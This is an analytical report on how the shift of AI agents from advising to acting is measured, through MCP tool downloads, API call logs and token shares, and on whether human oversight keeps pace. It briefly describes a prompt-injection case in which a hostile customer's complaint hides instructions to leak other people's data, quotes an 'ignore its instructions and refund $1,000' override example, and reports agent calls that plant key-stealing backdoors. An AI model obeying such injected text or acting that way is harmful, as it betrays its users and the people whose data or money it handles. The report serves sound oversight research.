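# AI agents that act rather than advise: how their share is measured and whether oversight keeps pace

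## From advice to action: the terms and the question

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out several steps towards a goal. It can edit a file, send a message or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot answers in text and leaves any action to the reader. This raises two questions: how much of what AI systems do is now action rather than advice, and whether the checks on them are keeping up. People often summarise the worry as "autonomy is outpacing guardrails", which can mean several different things.

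A customer writes to an online shop to say that one of the two lamps she ordered arrived broken. A clerk pastes her message into an AI assistant, which drafts a reply offering $40 back. The clerk reads the draft, sends it and enters the refund in the payment system. An agent given the same message looks up the payment, works out the price of one lamp, issues the refund and sends the email itself. The customer may receive the same email either way. But if the model misread the order and the lamp cost $14, the clerk using the assistant had a chance to notice the mistake before refunding the money.

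### Agents, tools and tool calls

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a narrower definition, in which the model must also control the workflow by choosing the next tool and recognising when the job is complete. A support bot that looks up one order number and stops might count as an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under OpenAI's, so totals from different sources may not cover the same systems.

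A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, some of that text is a structured request, such as the name of a refund tool, a payment number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. Each request is a tool call, the unit used to count activity in logs.

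Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. Its official documentation compares it to a USB-C port, because any compatible AI application can connect to any compatible tool. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through the protocol. The payments company Stripe provides one, and its page on npm, a public software registry, listed a tool for reading payment information and another for creating a refund. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted about 177,000 public MCP tools published by February 2026.

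The usual way of sorting tools comes from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. Perception tools let the model take in its environment, reasoning tools help it plan or calculate, and action tools directly affect the environment. The refund agent uses perception tools to read the message and the payment record, perhaps a calculator (a reasoning tool) to work out the amount, and action tools to issue the refund and send the email. NIST also counts logging in to an account and running code in a sealed-off test environment as actions, so an "action" in the statistics may have changed nothing important.

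The agent could also issue the refund by opening a web browser and clicking through the payment site as the clerk does. A browser is a general-purpose tool, which means it gives the agent an environment with no fixed list of possible actions. A call to a refund tool shows what the agent did, but a call to a "click" tool might issue a refund or close a cookie banner. Stein accepts that counting tools cannot classify what agents do with general-purpose ones.

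The action share is the fraction of agent tools, downloads or tool calls that involve actions, and it can differ a lot depending on which of the three is counted. For example, a developer who installs Stripe's server adds a download even if no agent ever calls the refund tool.

### Tools, autonomy and stakes

An agent's tools determine what it can do. Its autonomy is how far it proceeds without human direction or approval, and the stakes are how much harm an error would cause. Discussions of agents often conflate these, and so have some measurements. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent for "autonomy" on two attributes, impact and oversight. A combined score could place an agent that moves large sums under close supervision near one that sorts holiday photographs with no supervision. Stein's later study separates the two attributes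 and treats autonomy as a result of how the system is configured, whatever tools it has.

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Their five levels take their names from the role that remains for the user. Applied to the refund, they look roughly like this:

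| Role of the user | How the refund goes |
|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk decides each step, and the agent issues the refund only on the clerk's command. |
| Collaborator | The two divide the work: the clerk settles the amount, say, and the agent writes to the customer. |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the clerk for preferences, such as whether to offer a replacement lamp instead. |
| Approver | The agent does the whole job and turns to the clerk only if it gets stuck or the refund exceeds, say, $200. |
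| Observer | The agent decides everything and the clerk can only watch. |

The agent has the same refund tool in every row. An agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy, so it belongs near the top of the table rather than in the "approver" row. The labels can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user.

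Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the model's capability. Anthropic describes it as emerging in use from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. Reading the developer's settings is not enough to measure autonomy. A clerk who clicks "yes" on every prompt without reading is in practice an observer, and a model that stops to ask when it is unsure shows less autonomy than its settings permit. Anthropic's account therefore seems better for measurement, though it is harder to apply because it requires records of what people and agents actually did.

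On either account, a rising action share does not by itself show rising autonomy. Suppose the shop starts with an agent that can only look up payments and draft replies, so its action share of tool calls is zero. The shop then adds refund and email tools, with a prompt that makes the clerk approve each use. A typical case now takes five calls (read the message, find the payment, calculate the amount, issue the refund, send the email). Two of these are actions, so the share has risen to 40%, but the clerk still decides on every refund and email. If the shop later switches the prompts off, autonomy jumps while the action share stays at 40%.

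Real products work this way too. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* documentation describes agents that set up recipients and transfer funds while a person approves the sensitive money movements. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way for users and agents to interact. The clerk's application therefore determines whether a refund needs approval, and the published tool looks the same either way.

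An agent can also be highly autonomous without having any action tools. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background with nobody supervising it.

The action share still matters because action tools increase the harm that any later loosening of control could do. An agent without them can mislead its user, as Stein notes, but it cannot move money itself. It is also plausible that action tools lead to autonomy because people tire of approving actions as the number grows, but counting tools cannot test this claim about behaviour.

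Stakes also need to be assessed separately. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write data as well as read it, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. An action that is harder to reverse can still do less damage. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The shop cannot unsend that email, but it can ask a customer to return an overpayment. Even so, a clumsy email will usually do less damage than a refund that is 100 times too large.

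Risk also depends on which tools an agent has in combination. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool labels draws on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document. The refund agent has all three, since it reads payment records, opens messages from strangers and sends email. A hostile customer could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to send out other people's details, even though each tool looks reasonable on its own.

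### The guardrails

A guardrail, as used here, is any check that limits or reviews what an agent does. The main kinds are these:

- Restricted permissions limit which tools the agent may use and how, so that it might read any payment but refund no more than $50.
- Approval prompts hold an action until a person says yes.
- Isolated environments, or sandboxes, confine the agent to a walled-off system where its errors cannot reach the real one.
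- Automated review puts another program, often a second AI model, between the agent's request and its execution, to block requests that look dangerous.
- Monitoring afterwards means that people or software go through the record of what the agent did and look for trouble.
- The ability to interrupt and undo lets a person stop the agent halfway and reverse what it has already done.

A sandbox works well for an agent that writes software, because a person can inspect the code before releasing it. An agent that makes payments can't be sealed off from the payment system in this way. OpenAI considers a single guardrail unlikely to be enough, and its guide uses a refund request to show how several can be layered. In the example, a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to his account, and several filters examine the message before the agent can reach the refund function.

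Guardrails also differ in how strictly they constrain an agent. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool "read-only" or "destructive", and an application can use the label to decide whether to show a prompt. But the label is only a hint, and a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Guarantees have to come from sandboxing or network controls, as the MCP post explains.

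### Three meanings of "outpacing"

The claim that autonomy is outpacing guardrails could mean that a falling share of consequential actions is checked at all. This report calls this the coverage claim. Testing it requires a log of actions over time, an agreed rule for which of them are consequential, and a record of whether a person or a program reviewed each one. Review records are hard to get. A company that supplies the model may see the tool call but not the review. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that its customers may have people checking the output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

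People also disagree about what should count as a check. If only approval prompts count, coverage falls whenever a user stops approving each step and starts watching the agent instead. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not necessarily approving every action. That standard is reasonable for a draft document but less reassuring for a payment, where the person watching may see the mistake only after the money has gone. Coverage figures should therefore be reported separately for checks made before an action and checks made after it.

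The effectiveness claim is that the checks catch a falling share of the harmful actions they examine. Testing it requires measuring the miss rate, the fraction of harmful actions that a check lets through. The miss rate can't be calculated from approval records alone, because a 99% approval rate for refunds could mean that the clerk is careless or that the agent is right 99% of the time. Measuring it requires independent knowledge of which actions were harmful, either because experimenters planted them or because auditors reviewed a sample of approved actions. Showing a trend also requires repeating the test on comparable cases. The results should include false alarms, because a check that blocks every refund has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

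Finally there is the volume claim: actions grow faster than the checks improve, so more harm gets through even if each check is better than before. If N is the number of consequential actions, h the fraction that are harmful, c the fraction of harmful actions that any check examines and m the miss rate, then

harmful actions that get through = N × h × (1 − c × (1 − m)).

Suppose the shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, 1% of them wrong, and every refund goes through a check that misses a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 20 bad refunds get through. A year later the agent issues 100,000 refunds, still with 1% wrong, and a much better check misses only one in twenty. Now 50 get through. The check is four times as good, the risk per refund has fallen by three quarters, and the shop has two and a half times as many mistakes to deal with. If it also stops checking one wrong refund in ten, the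 number rises to 145. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Whether the shop's guardrails "kept pace" in the version with full coverage depends on whether we look at the rate or the total. The rate seems the right measure for a single customer. A regulator worried about many agents making the same mistake at once has more reason to look at the total.

The volume claim is the hardest to test, because testing it requires all four quantities for the same group of agents at two or more dates. Incident reports are a poor substitute because they cover only the harm that somebody noticed and chose to report, and they seldom include the number of actions that went well. The number of reports could double because checks got worse, because there were twice as many agents, or because more people were looking for harm.

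## Counts of published tools and their downloads

The best-known figure for the shift from advice to action comes from Stein's March 2026 study of MCP tools, which found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, the share rose from 21% to 71%. The study's abstract describes the headline figure as a share of "total usage", but the data are software installations.

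The direction of the change is probably right, but its size is much less certain, partly because installing a server with 25 tools counts 25 times as much as installing a server with one tool.

### From candidate servers to labelled tools

No complete list of MCP servers exists. The protocol has an official registry, but in February 2026 it was about a tenth the size of Smithery, a privately run registry. Stein therefore gathered candidates from several places. Most came from a search of GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for projects that mention "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred (bookmarked). The rest came from Smithery and two popular lists of servers.

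This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. Stein also kept only servers whose public descriptions clearly defined their tools. This left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools.

The same model then sorted each tool into one of eleven subcategories (one for perception, three for reasoning and seven for action), using the tool's name, description and inputs and a summary of the server. It relied on what the developer had written and had no data from running the tools, so a careless description could put a tool in the wrong group. Tools that a developer didn't document are not included.

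To check the labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers. Their labels for action, perception and reasoning matched the model's 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.7, a respectable score for categories without sharp boundaries.

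Disagreement on one label in five may sound alarming, but random errors would make the rise look smaller, not larger. Suppose the true action share went from 20% to 70% and the model mislabelled one tool in ten in each direction. The measured share would then go from 26% to 66%. (These numbers are invented.)

Labelling errors on popular servers are more worrying because they don't average out. The 13 most popular servers on npm account for 79% of its MCP downloads. On PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python software, the top 13 account for 43%. Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few of these servers could affect the results.

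The download counts come from npm and PyPI. Only 3,854 of the study's 19,388 servers, with 42,498 tools between them, could be matched to monthly downloads, so the headline percentages describe about a fifth of the servers. For the rest, the data show what the tools are for but not whether anybody installs them.

### Browsers and whole computers

In the first months after MCP's release, people mostly downloaded perception and reasoning tools. The early growth in action tools came mostly from tools for particular programs and services, such as calendars or social media accounts, and a little from tools that run code. Later growth came mainly from general tools for using a computer. Stein's main example is Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Other tools let an agent operate a mobile phone remotely or automate a Mac desktop.

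These tools also account for much of the steeper rise among registered companies. Company servers offer 8,469 of the 177,436 tools, under 5%, but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A few large firms could therefore shift the overall figure on their own by releasing browser and desktop tools.

General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so the growth came from what people chose to install. Stein reports that 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that can act, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools work in a constrained environment, such as a single company's database.

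The data can't establish Stein's inference that potentially consequential actions increasingly happen in the least controlled environments, though it may be true. Agents also use browsers to read. A developer might install Playwright so that a coding agent can look at the web page it has just built, or read documentation that has no dedicated tool. Playwright's "click" and "type" functions still count as action tools even if the agent never changes anything on a website. Some of the measured shift from perception to action could therefore be a shift from narrow reading tools to a general one. The human validators also had more trouble with the general-purpose label than with the action label. They agreed with the model on the general-purpose label for 72% of servers, with a kappa of only 0.3.

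Over the whole period, action tools made up 64.8% of downloads but only 36.0% of published tools. Half of all published tools (50.6%) are for perception. The study can therefore be quoted accurately to argue either that agents mostly look things up or that they mostly act. A count of published tools gives a tool on a hobbyist's server as much weight as one on Microsoft's browser server, while a count of downloads gives most of the weight to a few dozen popular servers. Of the servers themselves, 11,174 (58%) offer at least one action tool.

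The action share for the whole period, 64.8%, is also almost identical to the end point of 65%. Downloads grew so fast that most of them fell in the later months. If the action share had still been climbing steeply then, the figure for the whole period would be clearly below the end point. Most of the rise seems to have happened while downloads were still few, and the share then seems to have levelled off. Stein's fitted trend line, which flattens towards a limit, is consistent with this. The share of general-purpose tools had probably not levelled off in the same way, since it was 45.4% of downloads over the whole period and 50% at the end.

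Software development and other IT work account for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs and their tasks. O*NET includes a survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance has more action tools than expected for its stakes, and servers that can execute payments multiplied during the period.

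The stakes rating is a rough guide because it applies to the occupation, not the individual tool. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, although both tasks fall within high-stakes occupations. Finance stands out from the overall pattern, but that pattern is very weak, as the fitted curve relating an occupation's stakes to its number of action tools explains only about 3% of the variation.

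### How one installation becomes many tool downloads

npm and PyPI record downloads of a whole server, not of its individual tools. To get from servers to tools, Stein assumes that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it. The following invented example shows how much this can matter.

| Server | Installations | Action tools | Perception tools | Tool downloads | Of which actions |
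|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser control | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Web search | 900 | 0 | 1 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 3,400 | 2,000 |

Action tools account for 59% of tool downloads (2,000 of 3,400), though only 10% of installations include one. If each installation counted once, with its weight divided among the server's tools, the action share would be 8%. If the browser server's developer split the same functions into 40 action tools instead of 20, the action share of tool downloads would rise to 74% with no new installations.

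This is a practical problem because the number of tools varies widely between real servers. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026), which extracted tools from 4,962 MCP projects, reports an average of 17.65 tools per project. Most of those projects contain only a few tools, while a small fraction contain a large number. Stein's servers average about nine. The number of tools counted per server seems to depend partly on which projects a researcher includes and where the tool lists come from.

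The rule did not necessarily create the rise. General-purpose servers make up about 21% of published servers but only 14% of published tools, so on average they list fewer tools than narrow ones. The rule inflates the action share only if the popular action servers have long tool lists, which is plausible for browser control but not guaranteed. The rule makes only a modest difference to Stein's results by subject. IT work accounts for 90% of downloads when each server counts once and 94% when each tool does. The action share is more sensitive to the rule, though, because a single server often mixes actions with perception.

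The figures for general-purpose tools provide another check. If the 50% is a share of server installations, and 94% of those installations include an action tool, then at least 47% of all installations near the end of the period gave an agent some ability to act. That would be well below 65% but far above the 10% in the invented example. The calculation is uncertain because the paper applies the 94% to "server downloads", while Stein's blog post for the institute gives a similar figure, 95%, for "tool downloads". If the figure describes tool downloads, the lower bound no longer follows.

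Even a perfect count of installations would not measure how often tools are used. A developer who installs a server once and calls it every day for a year adds one download, while a developer whose coding agent starts on a fresh virtual machine for every job might add hundreds, even if the agent rarely calls the server. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers try out, not which ones companies run routinely. The study therefore relies more on relative trends than on totals. This helps only if the relation between downloads and use stayed about the same for action tools and perception tools, which nobody has shown.

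### Small early months and missing servers

The starting value is the weakest part of the comparison because it rests on few downloads. Monthly downloads were about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, and the period begins even earlier, in November 2024. Anthropic released MCP on the 25th of that month. In those first weeks, a single popular server could have swung the action share, and many of the people installing servers were probably trying out a new protocol.

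Stein's blog post gives the starting value as 24%, not the paper's 27%. Several other figures also differ by a point or two, so the post and the paper probably come from slightly different runs of the analysis. The three-point difference is small next to a rise of about 40 points, but it is a reason against treating the starting value as exact or calculating from it that the action share grew "2.4 times".

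This affects the trend line less, because the line weights each month by its downloads and the early months had very few. For the same reason, the line is weak evidence of where the share started.

Stein's study applies a single list of tools to every month in which people downloaded a server, even though the server's tools may have changed. For servers created before October 2025, the list is from 1 October 2025. For newer servers, it is from 1 February 2026. Suppose a server released in January 2025 could only look up invoices, and in August its developer added a tool for deleting them. The study would treat the January version as if it could already delete invoices.

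The measured rise therefore reflects only changes in which servers people installed, not the tools developers added to existing servers. If servers tended to start with reading tools and add action tools later, the early action share is too high and the real rise was steeper than 27% to 65%. If they tended to add more reading tools, the early share is too low and the real rise was smaller. I would guess that servers tended to add actions later, but the lists contain no evidence either way.

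Download counts also exclude some kinds of use entirely. Adding a ready-made connector to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, involves no download from npm or PyPI, and neither does using a server that a company runs remotely on its own machines. Office workers who connect an assistant to their email or calendar seem more likely than developers to use these routes, so the download data probably over-represent coding.

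Stein tested this with usage counts from Smithery, which include remotely hosted servers. IT tools made up 80% of uses there compared with 90% of downloads, so the downloads lean somewhat towards developers. The Smithery data give only a single total for January to August 2025, so they can't confirm the rise in actions. The geographical data are even more limited, covering only Python downloads of 528 servers with action tools, up to October 2025. About half of those downloads came from the United States, but Stein notes that PyPI's users are mostly Western, so the data may miss activity elsewhere.

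### Later and larger counts

The institute's dashboard of monthly tool installations covers the same period as the study, ending in February 2026. Other researchers have since counted more servers over a longer period, but they ask different questions, and their results are more relevant to the supply of tools than to the action share.

Supply kept growing for at least a month after Stein's data end. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub in June 2026 and found 148,919 distinct projects related to MCP. They kept the 33,319 that had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes to the code, which they took as some sign of serious work. New projects arrived in two waves. A small one peaked in April 2025, and a much larger one, with 49.5% of all the projects, peaked in March 2026. The apparent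 decline afterwards may be partly an artefact, since a project created in May had only a few weeks to collect three stars or 50 changes before the search.

The number of published tools can grow without more demand for them. AI agents now write many of these servers, which makes publishing one easier. Stein looked for traces of AI coding tools in the first month of each project's history and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. This method misses any help that leaves no trace, such as code copied from a chat window. The number of public tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, and some of that growth may come from servers that hardly anyone will install.

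Many of the tools also duplicate one another. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers 1,328,233 tools, extracted from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces. That is more than seven times Stein's total, though the two studies are less than a year apart. The paper sorts most of these tools into 58,915 distinct capabilities. Eighteen of the tools send an email through Gmail. A count of published tools includes all 18, though an agent with one of them gains little from the other 17.

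Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools under software development, compared with Stein's 67% for software and IT. Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions. Stein has one broad category for designing, implementing and maintaining IT systems. Tang and colleagues use 18 domains, with separate ones for infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence, and Stein would count much of the work in those domains as IT. Different sources may explain some of the rest, since Stein relied mainly on GitHub and read public descriptions, whereas Tang and colleagues read the code. Tang and colleagues don't divide tools into perception, reasoning and action, so their much larger dataset can't be used to check the 36% figure for published tools.

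Configuration files offer another way to measure adoption. An application that uses MCP servers reads a file that lists them, and some developers publish this file with their code. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) looked for such files in 16,165 public projects and matched them to a list of 78,302 possible servers. They found 5,138 distinct project-server pairs. Even if every pair involved a different server, about 93% of the servers on the list would appear in none of the matched files.

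People may still use the other servers, since most have no reason to publish their configuration. Tounoussi and colleagues also stress that listing a server is not the same as running it. Still, a developer adding a server to a shared project is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than an automated download is. Applying Stein's action labels to these links would help check the headline figure by showing what share of projects give an agent at least one action tool, without multiplying by the length of the tool list.

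### Cohere's end-to-end test

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, introduces the Agentic Task Ecosystem, a dataset of 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers that the company found in seven public directories in May 2026. Only 2.6% of these tools carry out a recorded work task from end to end. This seems at first to contradict Stein's result, because with so small a share it's hard to see how agents could be moving rapidly from advice to action.

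The results depend on what each study counts as success. Cohere's researchers matched each tool to the closest task description in O*NET, then asked a language model whether the tool performs that task. A tool fails if it only informs the person doing the work, or if it handles one step of a process that a person still coordinates. About 18,000 tools passed.

Stein would label the lamp shop's refund tool an action tool. The corresponding task in an occupational database would be something like resolving a customer's complaint, and issuing the refund is only one step of that, so the tool would probably fail Cohere's test, as would the email tool. But the refund tool is the kind of tool that matters for oversight, because a wrong refund costs the shop the same amount whether or not the tool could have handled the whole complaint.

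Cohere grouped the tools that didn't match an O*NET task into 1,136 categories of work and judged that 693 of these categories describe parts of recognisable tasks, smaller than the tasks O*NET lists. Another 411 combine parts of several O*NET tasks, as when a tool collects, organises and analyses meeting transcripts. A substantial share of the dataset is also infrastructure for agents, such as tools for registering them or managing their sessions.

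A tool can also pass the test without doing anything very consequential. Over a thousand tools match the single graphic design task of using software to generate new images. Producing an image may complete the task as O*NET describes it, but it changes little outside the agent until somebody publishes or sends the image.

The two headline numbers are also weighted differently. Cohere counts published tools, so its figure is best compared with the 36.0% of published tools that Stein labels as actions, rather than the 65% of downloads. If that 36% also held for Cohere's dataset, and if every tool that passed its test were an action tool, about 7% of the action tools would complete a recorded task by themselves, and the rest would change something in the world as part of a longer job.

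Cohere describes 2.6% as a floor because companies also build private servers, which are missing from public directories and plausibly do more routine office work. It also says its count can miss tools but never overcount them. That seems too strong, because the language model that judges the tools can also pass ones that should fail. Since so few tools pass, even a low error rate can inflate the count substantially. If the model wrongly passed 1% of the tools that should fail (an invented rate), that would add nearly 7,000, more than a third of the total that passed.

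Cohere tests tools one at a time, but agents combine them, so the 2.6% figure also doesn't measure how much work agents could take over. The lamp shop's agent can resolve the whole complaint with five tools that might each fail the test. Cohere found no agent tools for 419 of the 923 occupations in O*NET, which is better evidence of a limit, at least for public tools. For the other occupations, whether agents complete whole tasks depends on how they combine tools, which can be seen only in the calls they make.

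## Logs of what agents did

Companies that run AI models and tool servers can see the calls agents make, and several have published figures from their logs. These figures measure use rather than installation, so they avoid the main weakness of download counts. But each company sees only its own traffic and chooses what to count. The published shares range from 0.8% to 99.8%, mostly because the companies counted different things.

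### A million tool calls on Anthropic's API

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its Claude models. The calls came from thousands of customers in late 2025 and early 2026. They can include calls to private tools, which are left out of counts of published tools.

To protect customers' privacy, the researchers did not read the calls. Claude labelled each one instead, using the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A higher autonomy score means less human direction. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing calls than for judging any one of them. The researchers then grouped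 similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. These are some of the clusters near the extremes:

| What the calls do | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve and display patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
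| Release bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Whether an agent's call only reads data or takes an action doesn't show whether it is safe. Claude scored displaying a medical record as twice as risky as trading cryptocurrency, even though displaying a record changes nothing outside the agent. The score is defensible because a leaked diagnosis can't be taken back.

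Anthropic reports that only a few clusters scored high on both scales and that the vast majority of calls were low-risk. But a cluster's average can hide exceptions. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 refund calls might contain 990 small refunds that score 2 for risk and ten refunds of thousands of dollars that score 9. Its average would be 2.07, which would place it among the low-risk clusters. Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by only one or two customers would not appear.

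Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Coding's lead is smaller than in Stein's data, where IT work made up 90% of server downloads. This fits the suspicion that downloads over-represent developers.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 per million, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, including those that only read something. If a third of the calls changed something, irreversible ones would make up 2.4% of those changes.

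The 0.8% figure is sensitive to labeling errors because irreversible calls are so rare. If Claude wrongly flagged one reversible call in 200, those mistakes alone would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. If it flagged nothing wrongly but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but it could not inspect its customers' calls. Some relevant facts are also outside the conversation, such as whether the customer keeps backups that would make a deletion reversible.

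### What a single call leaves out

Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. It can see that an agent issued a refund, and usually what led up to it, but not what the agent did next or what the customer's other agents were doing. Some kinds of harm arise only from a series of actions. For example, an agent that may refund no more than $50 at a time could pay out $5,000 in 100 refunds, each of which would look like routine customer service.

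The share of calls that are irreversible does not determine the share of sessions that include one. A rate of 0.8% is one irreversible call in 125. If every agent made 125 calls per session and finished by emailing a customer, every session would include an irreversible action. If a few agents that send email made nearly all of the irreversible calls, hardly any other sessions would include one. Both cases produce the same 0.8%, but a company deciding where to put a human reviewer would want to know which one it was in.

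Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make more calls. A coding agent that edits files 200 times is 200 times as likely to enter the sample as an agent that makes one restaurant booking. Software's share of agents, or of the jobs people give them, could therefore be well below 50%. Anthropic acknowledges this and argues that the sample reflects the volume of agent activity rather than the range of uses.

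Some of the calls may also have had no real effect. Anthropic cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, in which developers test how a model behaves. An agent being tested calls a "send_email" tool in the same way as an agent at work, even if the tool sends nothing. Tests probably inflate the riskiest clusters especially, because people who test for dangerous behaviour set up dangerous situations. Some of the calls that Claude labelled irreversible may have been simulated too.

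Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, which makes that product more useful for studying supervision. But it is one product, used overwhelmingly for software, so its sessions cannot show how people supervise agents that handle refunds or medical records.

### Reads, writes and volume

Anthropic's study doesn't report what fraction of calls were actions. The nearest published figure comes from Atlassian, which makes Jira, a program teams use to track work. In an undated post about its MCP server, Atlassian reports that nearly a third of tool calls are writes, meaning an agent created or changed something instead of reading data. Typical writes include creating a work item, updating its status and recording a decision.

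This figure is the share of tool calls that take actions, which can't be calculated from download counts or lists of published tools. The server handles more than five million calls per working day, so a third would be over 1.6 million writes. Some of these writes come from people who aren't developers, since 44% of the server's users are outside software teams.

Atlassian's one-third share may not hold for other agents. Every call in its count goes to a system for storing and organising work, where a typical write changes a record that a colleague can change back. An agent that searches the web might write almost nothing, and one that controls a browser might mostly click. The share also depends on how Atlassian designed its tools. If an agent needs three searches to find a work item and one call to update it, the write share is 25%. A search tool that finds the item at the first attempt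 would raise the share to 50%, even though the agent makes the same change.

Atlassian was also promoting its server, and it presents the writes as evidence that agents are "fully participating" in the work. The promotion is a reason for caution about that interpretation more than about the number. The post gives one undated figure, so it can't show whether the write share is rising. Atlassian released new features for multi-step writing on the same day, which could change the share later.

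The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, and more than doubled during August alone. The overall increase works out to roughly one doubling a month. The post doesn't give the number of calls in January, so the total could still be small.

It also does not separate reads from writes. In its example of a typical request, a user asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting, and the model checks a calendar, finds recent messages and emails, and reads documents. That one request produces several calls, none of which changes anything. At the cloud hosting company Railway, daily MCP users grew by more than 500% from July to August. The most common calls there included deployments, which change what is running, and logs, which an agent presumably only reads.

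Some of the growth also reflects OpenAI's product decisions. The Foundation notes that OpenAI was expanding how users find connected tools and bringing ChatGPT full MCP support, including tools that take actions. The share of calls that take actions could rise as the new tools arrive, or fall if people mostly connect their calendars and documents. There could be many more actions even if the share fell. If calls grew 98-fold, the share would have to drop to about a hundredth of its January level to keep the number of actions constant. The growth in calls may therefore matter more than the action share for the claim about volume.

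### Codex and the problem with tokens

OpenAI's own study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), compares the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work, with the use of ChatGPT. The team includes researchers affiliated with Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, and OpenAI paid two of the academics as contractors. As in Anthropic's study, automated classifiers labelled the data so that researchers did not have to read people's messages.

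The headline figures are shares of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens for OpenAI's staff across the two products. The share was 63.3% for users with business accounts outside OpenAI and 16.5% for individual users.

Nearly all of OpenAI's active staff used Codex, but outside the company only 17.3% of active organisational users and fewer than 1% of individual users did. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* puts the organisational share at just above zero in August 2025, so it has risen fast.

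Token shares overstate how many tasks people give to agents because an agent's task usually takes far more text. Someone who asks ChatGPT what an error message means gets a few paragraphs. If the same person asks Codex to fix the error, it may write a plan, several versions of the code and a test before it reports back. Suppose an office brings 100 tasks to AI in a week. Chat handles 95 of them at 600 tokens each, and an agent handles five at 20,000 tokens each. The agent then has 64% of the tokens and 5% of the tasks. (The numbers are invented, but the result is close to the 63.3% for organisations.)

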